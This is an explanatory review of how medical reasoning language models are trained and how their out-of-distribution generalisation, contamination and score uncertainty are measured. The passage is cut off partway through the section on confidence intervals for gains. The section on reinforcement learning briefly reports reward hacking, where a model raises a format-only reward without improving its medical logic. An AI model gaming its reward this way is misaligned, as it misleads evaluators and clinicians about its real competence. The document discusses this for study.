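# Out-of-distribution generalisation of medical reasoning models: how it is measured and why gains may not carry over

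## How medical reasoning models are trained and tested

A medical reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a clinical question in writing before answering. Most are general-purpose models that developers have trained further on medical text, exam questions or worked solutions. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples Me-LLaMA, which builds on Meta's Llama models, and MedGemma, which Google derived from its Gemma models. Google launched MedGemma's successor, MedGemma 2, in early December 2026. *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) describes it as an open model for parsing health records and medical literature.

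Developers usually measure progress with exam questions, often from the same collections that supplied the training material. A higher score may then mean that the model has become better at medicine, or only at that kind of exam question. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what goes into the training and what is in the tests.

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. In a typical question, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip. He has no sores or rash. His urine contains white blood cells but no blood or protein, and a urine culture grows nothing. What is the most likely cause: (A) *Chlamydia trachomatis*, (B) systemic lupus erythematosus, (C) *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* or (D) *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that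 causes syphilis? A written chain of reasoning might run as follows.

> White cells in the urine suggest inflammation of the urinary tract. The culture is negative, so the usual bladder bacteria are unlikely. Chlamydia does not grow on a routine culture, and his recent unprotected sex is consistent with it. Early syphilis normally shows as a painless sore, and he has none. Lupus affecting the kidneys would tend to cause blood or protein in the urine. Tuberculosis can also cause white cells in the urine with a negative culture, but it takes longer than three days to develop. The answer is A.

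Researchers call such text a chain of thought. A model without reasoning training might output only the letter.

### From general text to worked solutions

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of unlabelled text. Sha and colleagues put the amount at 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. The model gains much of its medical knowledge at this stage, but the text may also contain exam questions later used to test it, a problem usually called contamination. Jin and colleagues took their questions from material that was freely accessible online, so any later model may have been trained on some of them.

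Some developers then add domain-adaptive pretraining, which continues the same prediction task on medical text. The text they choose varies considerably. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MedFound's developers combined biomedical literature with clinical data, while EHR-R1's developers used 3.5 million patient records that follow people over time. Many medical reasoning models are trained without this stage.

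Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples to imitate rather than on open-ended text. In its simplest form, each example pairs a question with its correct answer, and training raises the probability that the model produces that answer. For the man in the example, the target is just "A". Along with any medicine it learns, the model practises the exam format, where exactly one of a few listed options is right.

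The variant that matters more for reasoning models adds a chain of thought to each example. Because doctors are expensive, developers commonly have a stronger "teacher" model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, write the reasoning, and then train the smaller model to reproduce it token by token. Ren and colleagues describe several attempts to keep out bad reasoning. For example, the developers of HuatuoGPT-o1 had teacher models validate the chains, and those of Meerkat generated theirs from medical textbooks. Such precautions seem worthwhile, since Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs*, warn that unverified chains can teach a model to write fluent but logically flawed reasoning, and that a student model may copy the teacher's phrasing without the causal understanding behind it.

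### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own attempts, and an automatic check compares each final answer with the answer key. Training therefore does not require written-out solutions.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the question above. Developers sample them with some randomness, so the chains differ. Two end in A, three in C because the reasoning settled on the negative culture and ignored the three-day course, and the other three end in D. The check gives the two correct attempts a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm for this step, the next move is to score each attempt against its own group:

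advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

With two of the eight attempts correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update changes the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, with a limit on how far a single update can move the model. The cycle then repeats with other questions and new attempts. If all eight attempts had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the question would not have contributed to the update.

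PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the reward predicted by a second network, called a critic. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory a critic would need.

Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain of reasoning that reaches the correct option through a false statement about syphilis receives the same reward as a sound one. A random guess among four options is also right a quarter of the time. Developers sometimes add further terms to the reward. Ma and colleagues describe a general form that is a weighted sum of answer accuracy, the validity of the reasoning steps and, for images, whether the model pointed to the right region. In practice, the reasoning term may only check formatting, and they note that a model can then raise its reward by tidying its output without improving its medical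 logic, which is an example of reward hacking.

Developers often start with SFT on copied reasoning and then refine the model with reinforcement learning, as Ren and colleagues report for Baichuan-M2 and MedGemma. AlphaMed's developers instead applied rule-based rewards to multiple-choice questions, without any copied reasoning. Because a model can go through several training stages, the gain from RLVR is the improvement over the model just before RLVR, which may already have gone through SFT on the same questions. Here "base model" always means the model before the stage under study.

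### The standard tests

Seven tests recur in the literature. The table gives their origin, format and size, and draws largely on counts from *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) and from Ren and colleagues.

| Test | Origin of the questions | Format | Size | Public training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English part) | US licensing exams, real and mock | Four options; some researchers use five | 1,273 test questions | Yes, 10,178 questions |
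| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | Four options | 4,183 development questions, the usual basis for scores | Yes, most of a total of 194,000 |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research articles | Yes, no or maybe, with the abstract supplied | 1,000 labelled questions in all | Yes |
| MMLU, medical parts | Six subjects from a general knowledge test | Four options | 1,089 | No |
| MMLU-Pro Health | Health category of a harder successor to MMLU | Up to ten options | 818 | No |
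| MedXpertQA Text | US licensing and specialty board exams, textbooks | Ten options | 2,450 | No |
| HealthBench | Health conversations written with physicians | Free text, graded against written criteria | 5,000 | No |

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, lists MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA among those that come with training data. That data is an obvious choice for training a medical reasoning model, so a model that scores well on these benchmarks' test questions has often been trained on questions of the same kind.

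How closely the training questions resemble the test questions depends on how the dataset was split. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates from MedQA and then split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. Two questions from the same mock exam can easily end up in the training and test sets. *MedMCQA* (2022), which covers 21 medical subjects, splits by exam instead. This makes the test questions somewhat less similar to the training questions, though the style and subjects stay the same.

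Zuo and colleagues built MedXpertQA because older tests had become too easy. They started from 37,543 questions and removed those that were easy for people or existing models, including any that at least one of their basic filter models answered correctly in all four attempts. They then had language models reword the remaining questions and add wrong options, to make memorised answers less useful, and had licensed physicians review the results. Models of that generation scored low partly because the questions that were easy for them had been removed. A separate image part has five options per question. Papers give different counts for the MMLU-Pro material because Zuo and colleagues use a narrower medical selection of 586 questions.

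Unlike multiple-choice tests such as MedQA, HealthBench asks the model to write a reply to a conversation. A second model, originally GPT-4.1, checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. *Introducing HealthBench*, on OpenAI's forum, credits 262 physicians across 60 countries with contributing to the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it has 48,000 evaluation points and that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. A HealthBench score is a share of available points, so a score of 58 is not equivalent to 58% correct on MedQA.

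### Where scores stand in late 2026

Models have now reached the maximum score on MedQA. The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 got 36.7% of the English questions right. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 96% in 2024. In September 2026, Darwin, a model from the company OpenEvidence, scored 100%, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). The medical parts of MMLU also leave little room for improvement; o1-preview already scored 99% on the genetics questions.

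Scores on MedXpertQA have risen faster than much of the literature suggests. In early 2025, Zuo and colleagues measured 44.7% for o1 on a tenth of the text questions, compared with 42.6% for medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams. In May 2026, Warner and colleagues still called the benchmark "largely unsolved" because 61 models, most of them open and many of them small, averaged about 24%. That description was already out of date for the strongest models. Wizwand's *Text evaluation on MedXpertQA Text Only*, a page of collected results, listed Gemini 3 Pro at 78.2% in April. In May, Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on MedXpertQA Expert 2450* listed the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 66%. It also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro a second time, at 58.9%, presumably with other settings, so differences of a few points between such figures mean little.

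Results on the image part of MedXpertQA hint at a problem with public tests. The data company Mercor compared models' scores on the original questions with their scores on 200 held-out ones. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 79.5% to 64.7%, Claude Opus 5 from 79.8% to 64.1%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 83.5% to 62.7%, which moved it from first of the three to last. Either contamination or harder held-out questions would produce such a drop, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which did. With only 200 held-out questions, the order of the three models on that set could also easily be due to chance.

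Scores on HealthBench are lower and have barely risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 58.3, only 1.3 points more than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 36.6 on a subset of hard conversations. These scores include a penalty for long answers, which would otherwise gain points simply by covering more criteria. OpenAI thinks the strongest models are near the test's "noise ceiling", where further differences in score would be a poor guide to quality. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, a newer version built on clinicians' own tasks, where Astra scores 64.7. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 58.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.1%, both from OpenAI's own runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.4 beat physicians on HealthBench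 Professional even when they had unlimited time and web access.

Very little of the research on training studies models this strong. To train a model and compare its performance before and after, researchers need its weights and enough computing power, so most studies use open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Med-RLVR, an early experiment with RLVR on medical questions, used a 3-billion-parameter model. These open models are far behind the frontier. On Wizwand's April list, Gemini 3 Pro scores 78.2%, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma 21.8%, and the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5 16.4%, where guessing among ten options would give 10%.

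Results from small models may not hold for the strongest ones, partly because a small model may lack facts that a large one learned in pretraining. A small model may also lose marks for the form of its answers rather than their medical content. Warner and colleagues found that smaller models, and medically fine-tuned ones, more often gave a correct answer in a form that an ordinary grading script would have marked wrong. Training that fixes the form will raise a small model's score but would do much less for a model that already follows the instructions.

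## What counts as out of distribution, and how to score transfer

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on MedQA's training questions and its score on the MedQA test questions rises by ten points. Whether the improvement carries over to other questions depends on which questions the developer chooses and what they compare the new score with.

The usual definitions come from statistics. Let P be the training distribution, which one can picture as an endless supply of questions and answers of the kind in the training data. Let Q be the target distribution, the supply of questions on which someone wants the model to work. The expected accuracy of a model f under P is the probability that f gets a random question from P right:

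acc_P(f) = average, over (x, y) from P, of [1 if f(x) = y, otherwise 0]

where x is a question and y its correct answer. Replacing P with Q gives acc_Q(f). Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, use this set-up for image classifiers, and estimate acc_P on items that come from P but that the model did not train on. Any real test is a finite sample, so its score only estimates the expected accuracy and needs a confidence interval.

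A test is in-distribution (ID) when its questions have the same source, format and labelling scheme as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ in some respect. Papers often specify neither which training data the test is being compared with nor how it differs.

### Which training data?

Each stage of a medical reasoning model's training has its own distribution. MedXpertQA, with ten answer options per question and specialty board material, is out of distribution for a model fine-tuned on MedQA, but the same questions may have been in the model's pretraining text. Most developers do not disclose that text, so outsiders can usually establish only how a test relates to the fine-tuning data.

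*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) reviews 619 language-processing experiments and records the "locus" of each, meaning the stages, such as training and testing, between which the data differ. It uses the label "assumed shift" for studies presented as tests of generalisation in which the researchers didn't check how the test data relate to the training data, sometimes because they had no access to the training data. The share of these studies was growing, probably because models were being trained on large, undisclosed corpora.

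Medical papers also disagree on what "out of distribution" (OOD) means. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean absent from pretraining, while the paper on ChexReason, a model for chest X-rays, calls one test set both in-distribution and OOD. An "OOD accuracy of 61%" therefore means very little unless the reader knows how the test differs from the training, for example that the model was trained with RLVR on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones.

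### Which respect?

The table gives a medical example of each of the main kinds of shift.

| What differs | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Question source | Licensing questions from MedQA | Questions from MedBullets, a bank for board preparation |
| Answer format | Questions with four options | The same questions without the options |
| Label scheme | X-rays on which a doubtful shadow counts as pneumonia | X-rays on which such a shadow counts as "uncertain" |
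| Hospital | Tissue slides from several hospitals | Slides from another hospital, with different staining |
| Language | Patients' questions in English | Patients' questions in Chinese |
| Specialty | Internal medicine | Dentistry or paediatric surgery |
| Task | Choosing a diagnosis | Assigning a billing code to a hospital stay |
| Time | Cases up to 2024 | Cases from 2026 |

Most of these shifts change the inputs but not the correct answer to a given question, which statisticians call covariate shift. A new label scheme changes the correct answer for the same X-ray, and medical skill won't help a model with that unless someone tells it the new scheme. Changes over time can cause both kinds of shift, because new diseases bring new questions and revised guidelines change the answers to old ones. Sha and colleagues treat change over time as a separate problem from variation between patients,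 institutions and documentation practices, partly because a model that passed its tests can later become unreliable even if no one has altered it.

Shifts also vary greatly in size, and going from one multiple-choice exam to another is a small one. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on MedQA and MedBullets, both in four-option form. Every model scored lower on MedBullets, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not train the models, so treating MedQA as in-distribution for all 14 would make this an assumed shift in the review's sense.

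Changing the question format had a much larger effect in the same study. For 12 of the models, the researchers withheld the answer options and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge the written answers. Mean accuracy over three exams fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of the drop occurs because models can no longer guess from the options. If a model either knows an answer or picks one of four options at random, a score of 82.3% means it knows about 76% of the answers, so guessing accounts for roughly 6 of the 31 points. Some questions also become vaguer without their options, particularly those that ask "which of the following". The two MedGemma models, the only medically specialised ones, lost the most (40.0 and 37.6 points), and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. They may be right, but they did not test the general models from which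 Google built MedGemma, and on MedBullets alone the smaller MedGemma lost only 28.4 points, close to the average.

Exam questions and clinical notes differ in several ways at once. An exam question is a tidy paragraph that includes the facts needed for the answer. A note may run to pages of abbreviations, copied passages and contradictions, written in one hospital's style, and the task may be to summarise it or extract a code. If a model trained on exam questions does badly on notes, researchers can't tell from the score alone which of these differences was responsible. To find out, they need tests that change one difference at a time.

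### Four measures of transfer

Let f be the trained model and b its base model. Researchers can report:

- the absolute OOD score, acc_Q(f)
- the drop, acc_P(f) − acc_Q(f)
- the gain on each test, which is acc_P(f) − acc_P(b) for the ID test and acc_Q(f) − acc_Q(b) for the OOD test
- the difference in gains, which is the ID gain minus the OOD gain

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the absolute OOD score and the drop among the standard measures. Neither measure includes a comparison with the base model, so they can't show whether training helped. The following invented example illustrates this, with scores in per cent correct.

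| Test | Base model | Trained model | Gain | Drop from ID exam | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID exam | 60 | 75 | +15 | – | – |
| Specialty board exam (OOD) | 35 | 47 | +12 | 28 | 3 |
| Reworded licensing exam (OOD) | 55 | 47 | −8 | 28 | 23 |

The trained model scores 47% on both the board exam and the reworded exam, 28 points below its ID score, so the two results look equally bad if only the drops are compared. But the board exam is harder, and the base model already scored 25 points below its own ID score on it, so most of the improvement from training carried over. On the reworded exam, the base model scored only 5 points below its ID score, and training made the model worse.

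The difference in gains avoids this mistake because it equals the trained model's drop minus the base model's drop, so whatever makes a test equally harder for both models cancels out. The gains themselves should still be reported alongside it, because a difference of zero may mean that training helped equally on both tests or that it had no effect on either.

Percentage points are also an imperfect unit, because the same gain can remove very different shares of a model's errors. Going from 90% to 95% removes half of them, while going from 40% to 45% removes a twelfth. When the base model is already close to the maximum on the ID exam, as is now common on MedQA, the ID gain has to be small, and the difference in gains will make transfer look better than it is. Averaging gains across tests can also hide differences between them. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) averages the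 gains within a domain, weighting each test by its number of questions and repeated runs. With such weights, MedMCQA would count more than three times as much as MedQA, so the gains on each test are worth reporting as well.

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) tries to measure test difficulty directly for image classifiers. It finds that OOD sets contain more of the images that confuse models, which explains much of the drop in accuracy. But it measures confusion using models that learned from the same training data, and misleading patterns in that data cause part of the confusion, so this measure does not cleanly separate difficulty from failure to transfer. Human scores are a better measure of difficulty. If people do equally well on two tests and a model does not, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. MedBullets has no published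 human score, which is one reason models' lower scores on it are hard to interpret.

### Effective robustness and what became of it

Researchers in image recognition ran into the problem with the drop some years earlier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from a pair of hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is better on both tests, yet it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To compare such models, they fitted a curve β through ordinary models, so that β(a) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model with standard accuracy a. They then defined

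effective robustness of f = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f))

If ordinary models with 90% on the standard test typically reach 78% on the shifted one, the second model has an effective robustness of −2 points. They paired this with "relative robustness", the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention produces in a given model, which is the same as the OOD gain. Both need to be positive. On a test with video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. Their accuracy on the shifted test fell, but by less than the drop in their standard accuracy would predict.

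Most of the 204 classifiers that Taori and colleagues examined lay close to the curve. Miller and colleagues extended the result to more than 3,000 trained models and several further shifts. When they rescaled the two accuracies, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line, and longer training or more data moved a model along that line. If the same held for medical language models, a higher score on MedQA would reliably bring higher scores elsewhere, and the worry about exam training would largely disappear.

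Higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy does not always mean higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and a medical dataset was among the first exceptions. Camelyon17 consists of images of breast cancer tissue, with a test set from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the same dataset in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of existing networks for one to ten passes through the data, and within almost every network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. Earlier studies had missed this because they compared finished models from many different networks. Four of five further datasets showed the same reversal to some extent.

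This happens because some cues are useful under P and misleading under Q. For instance, a classifier might learn to associate a staining colour with tumours because the two occur together at the training hospitals, while at other hospitals that colour occurs with healthy tissue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produces the reversal with images of digits whose colour partly predicts the answer. The reversal appeared when some training labels were wrong and the models trained until they fitted even those labels. It disappeared when training stopped early. For exam training, this suggests testing a model at several points during the run instead of only at the end.

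Effective robustness is also difficult to apply to language models. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that a curve based on a single ID test makes sense only if that test is ID for every model. Models like CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, had seemed unusually robust when ImageNet was the only ID test, but their advantage shrank when several ID tests covered the training data of all the models. Medical language models nearly always differ in their pretraining data, so a curve fitted across them would have the same problem, whereas a model's gain over its own base can be measured without a curve.

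In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) recommend using several OOD tests. They fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets during training. After they removed the part of each OOD score that ID accuracy predicts, the remainders on different OOD tests were positively related for some models and negatively related for others. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one unseen dataset and 49.7% on another, where chance is 50%. The study covers a single task and no model above 32 billion parameters, but its recommendation seems right for medicine too. For example, a good result on MedMCQA after training on MedQA is weak evidence about performance on clinical notes.

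### The choice of baseline

A gain depends partly on the base score, which researchers have some freedom to choose. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a model scores 30% on an OOD exam with a bare prompt, and 42% with a prompt that asks it to reason and shows the expected answer format. It scores 38% after SFT and 41% after subsequent RLVR. The OOD gain is then 11 points over the base model with the bare prompt, −1 over the base model with the better prompt, and 3 over the SFT checkpoint.

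All these figures are correct. The 3 points are the effect of RLVR alone. The −1 matters to a hospital that could use the original model with a good prompt instead of training it. The 11 points are the easiest to misread because they include gains that a one-sentence instruction would have produced. Small models are especially likely to show such gains because, as the previous section described, they often lose marks for the form of their answers.

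The label "base model" is therefore worth checking in every paper. Hu and colleagues compare 18 models with their bases. Seven of the bases are distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which had already learned to imitate R1's written reasoning, and three more are SFT checkpoints, judging by their names. For these ten, the gains measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model that already reasons in writing. The effect of reasoning training as a whole could be quite different. Hu and colleagues also run every model with its own default prompt, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal use an identical prompt throughout. Using default prompts means the study compares prompts as well as models, but an identical prompt may suit one model better than another. It is safest to give the base model the best prompt one can find and to report the plain comparison as well.

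### Checking for contamination

Researchers can easily check their own fine-tuning data for questions from an OOD test. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that 0.08% to 0.24% of eight-word sequences overlapped between its SFT data and four medical tests. A comparison by meaning flagged 12 pairs of similar questions. Eight pairs shared only stock phrases, such as a patient's age and sex, and the developers removed the other four from training. The model also scored 73.0% on 100 new questions written by physicians, compared with an average of 75.1% on the standard tests. The paper concludes that memorisation cannot explain its results. This is too strong, because a score on 100 questions could easily be off by eight points, and the overlap figures don't cover pretraining data.

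One way to check whether a test item was in the pretraining data is to see whether a model can fill in missing text. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives models the title and first sentence of a published case report and asks for the exact second sentence. It concludes that the models had probably not memorised the reports. Nananukul and Kejriwal show models only the answer options and ask for the question. The best model produced a match for 26.8% of questions and the weakest for 9.3%. Some of the matches must come from inference, since four distinctive options reveal a good deal about the question. Models were also more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the answer options shown and 14.5 without them, but easy questions are probably easier both to reconstruct and to answer. More reassuringly,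 every model answered most questions (56% to 71%) correctly but could not reconstruct them, although failing to reconstruct a question does not prove that it is new to the model.

Subtracting the base model's score only partly corrects for contamination from pretraining. The contamination affects both the base model and the trained model, but further training may make a model better at recalling answers from its pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds strong signs that Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which medical developers also use, were trained on public mathematics problems, and argues that this makes results from reinforcement learning unreliable.

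Statistical detectors could offer a more general way to check for contamination, but they are not yet reliable enough. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three on 25 models, including MedGemma and the medical model Meerkat, and the detectors were right in 201 of 335 trials. One method compares how well a model predicts the suspect text with how well it predicts text it cannot have seen. It can falsely report contamination when the two texts differ only in style. Another method checks whether showing a model examples from a dataset helps it predict the rest, since examples should help less with familiar material. It gave similar scores to the training and test parts of the same dataset. A check on MedQA has to distinguish these parts, because only the training part is legitimate to train on. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public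 Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) also reports many false positives on medical image questions, and treats a positive result as circumstantial evidence.

A private test set avoids much of the contamination that can inflate scores on public cases. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a benchmark that releases 30% of its cases and keeps 70% private. To see how cheating would affect scores, its developers deliberately contaminated two systems. They put the public cases and their expert recommendations in one system's prompt, and fine-tuned the other, a small MedGemma model, on 330 public examples. Both scored nearly perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

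### Tests from recent cases

The other way to guarantee unseen questions is to write them from cases that became public after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) draws on dermatology case reports from 2025 onwards. Of 1,372 candidates, 96 had been public earlier, for instance as preprints, despite their recorded year. After removing them, the researchers had 998 open-ended questions from 893 reports. Training cutoffs can also be vague, so *Performance of Large Language Models in Supporting Medical Diagnosis and Treatment* (2025) grades the risk of contamination. It rates contamination with a 2024 medical exam as highly unlikely for models whose data ends before November 2024, when the exam probably went online, and as a medium risk for those with a cutoff shortly afterwards.

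Two larger tests are designed to be updated regularly. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has 6,605 questions based on 1,407 case reports that journals published in the first half of 2025, with an update planned every six months. In its pilot study, GPT-5 scored 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points less on cases from after its cutoff. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects cases every week from online medical communities in English and Chinese, and grades free-text replies against criteria that a model derives from physicians' answers. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoff than on the whole collection, by at most 3.99 points. The whole collection includes the recent cases, so the gap between old and new cases must be somewhat wider.

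Both groups interpret these falls as signs of contamination, but acknowledge that models also lack knowledge from after their cutoff. The newer cases may also be harder, which would explain why most models' scores fell together. To investigate, Yan and colleagues let six models look up medical sources for cases from January 2026. GLM-4.5 had scored 22.5% on the whole collection and 16.2% on the January cases, and its January score rose to 20.5% with the sources. GPT-5.2's score rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%. GLM-4.5's improvement suggests that missing knowledge matters for some models, but Yan and colleagues did not give the models the same sources for the older cases, where looking things up might have helped just as much.

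To judge a training method, it would be more useful to compare gains on old and new cases. If the trained model improves on the base model by as much on the new cases as on the old ones, memory of the old cases is unlikely to explain the gain. The new cases have to postdate all the data used to train either model, including the training data of any stronger teacher model that wrote the reasoning for SFT. Such tests also go out of date quickly, since case reports from early 2025 may well be in the training data of models released in late 2026.

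## Confidence intervals on accuracy and on gains

Researchers can compare a model's gains on two tests only if they know both gains precisely enough. Each gain depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. On the usual medical tests, this chance error is a few percentage points, so it can easily hide a real difference between the two gains or make one appear where there is none.

### The interval on one accuracy

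*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024, not the Miller of *Accuracy on the Line*) treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen population of similar questions, which is P or Q in the previous section. The aim is to estimate p, the model's expected accuracy over that population.

Score each question 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it does not, so that the average score is p. A right answer has probability p and lies 1 − p above the average. A wrong answer has probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

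p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent draws add up, so the number of right answers among n questions has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

standard error of an accuracy = √(p(1 − p)/n)

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Since nobody knows p, researchers put the observed accuracy in its place and get the usual 95% interval:

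observed accuracy ± 1.96 × standard error

A model that answers 60% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions correctly has a standard error of 1.37 points, so its 95% confidence interval is about ±2.7 points, or 57.3% to 62.7%. For a model that scores 50% on the 818 questions of MMLU-Pro Health, the interval is about ±3.4 points. If many researchers each drew their own 1,273 questions from the same pool and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

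| Test | Questions | Margin at 50% correct | Margin at 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, development set | 4,183 | ±1.5 | ±1.2 |
| MedXpertQA Text | 2,450 | ±2.0 | ±1.6 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | ±2.7 | ±2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro Health | 818 | ±3.4 | ±2.7 |
| A set of 100 new questions | 100 | ±9.8 | ±7.8 |

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. If a paper omits the margin, readers can calculate it from the published accuracy and the number of questions.

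### Small tests and scores near 100%

The formula breaks down for a perfect score. OpenEvidence's model Darwin scored 100% on MedQA, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which would mean the model could never get a licensing question wrong.

Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are also inaccurate in less extreme cases. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 sets of results for each, at each of four test sizes from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

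The formula computes the standard error from the observed accuracy, so a lucky score near 100% makes the margin of error too small. A symmetrical interval also fits badly near 100%, because there is more room for error below the score than above it.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems by working backwards. It includes every candidate value of p for which the observed accuracy a would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the candidate value instead of from a:

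(a − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n, where z = 1.96

Solving this quadratic inequality for p gives the two limits:

[a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In a study covered in a later section, which used only 68 exam questions, a model that gets 63 right (92.6%) has a simple interval of 86.4% to 98.9% and a Wilson interval of 83.9% to 96.8%. The Wilson interval excludes a true accuracy of 98% because a model that accurate would very rarely miss five of 68 questions. For Darwin, assuming it answered all 1,273 questions, the Wilson interval is 99.7% to 100%. At 60% on MedQA, the two methods agree to within 0.04 points, so there is no disadvantage to always using Wilson.

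Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all accuracies are equally likely works about as well. They do not dispute that the simple formula is adequate for thousands of questions, and it is also fine for a whole test the size of MedQA. It becomes doubtful when researchers split the results into smaller groups. For example, dividing MedQA into twenty specialties would leave an average of about 64 questions in each.

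F1 scores, which are common in work on medical images, need another formula because they are not averages over questions. For a single finding,

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of true positives, FP of false alarms and FN of missed cases. Bowyer and colleagues give an approximate standard error:

standard error of F1 = √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) ÷ (2TP + FP + FN))

Neither formula includes the images that the model correctly leaves unflagged, so F1 can be very imprecise even on a large test set. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and a model finds 12 of them and raises 8 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.60, with a margin of about ±0.18. Even that margin is rough with so few cases, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval here too. Macro-F1 is also affected by much of this error because it gives rare findings the same weight as common ones.

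### The interval on a gain

Researchers measure a gain by giving the same questions to the base model and the trained model and comparing their accuracy. The rest of this section uses one invented example, in which a developer trains a model on MedQA's training questions. Its accuracy rises from 47.1% to 53.0% on the MedQA test, which is in-distribution, and from 49.0% to 51.0% on MMLU-Pro Health, which is out-of-distribution. The gains are about 6 and 2 points.

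| Number of questions | MedQA | MMLU-Pro Health |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 476 | 306 |
| Only the trained model right | 199 | 111 |
| Only the base model right | 123 | 95 |
| Both models wrong | 475 | 306 |
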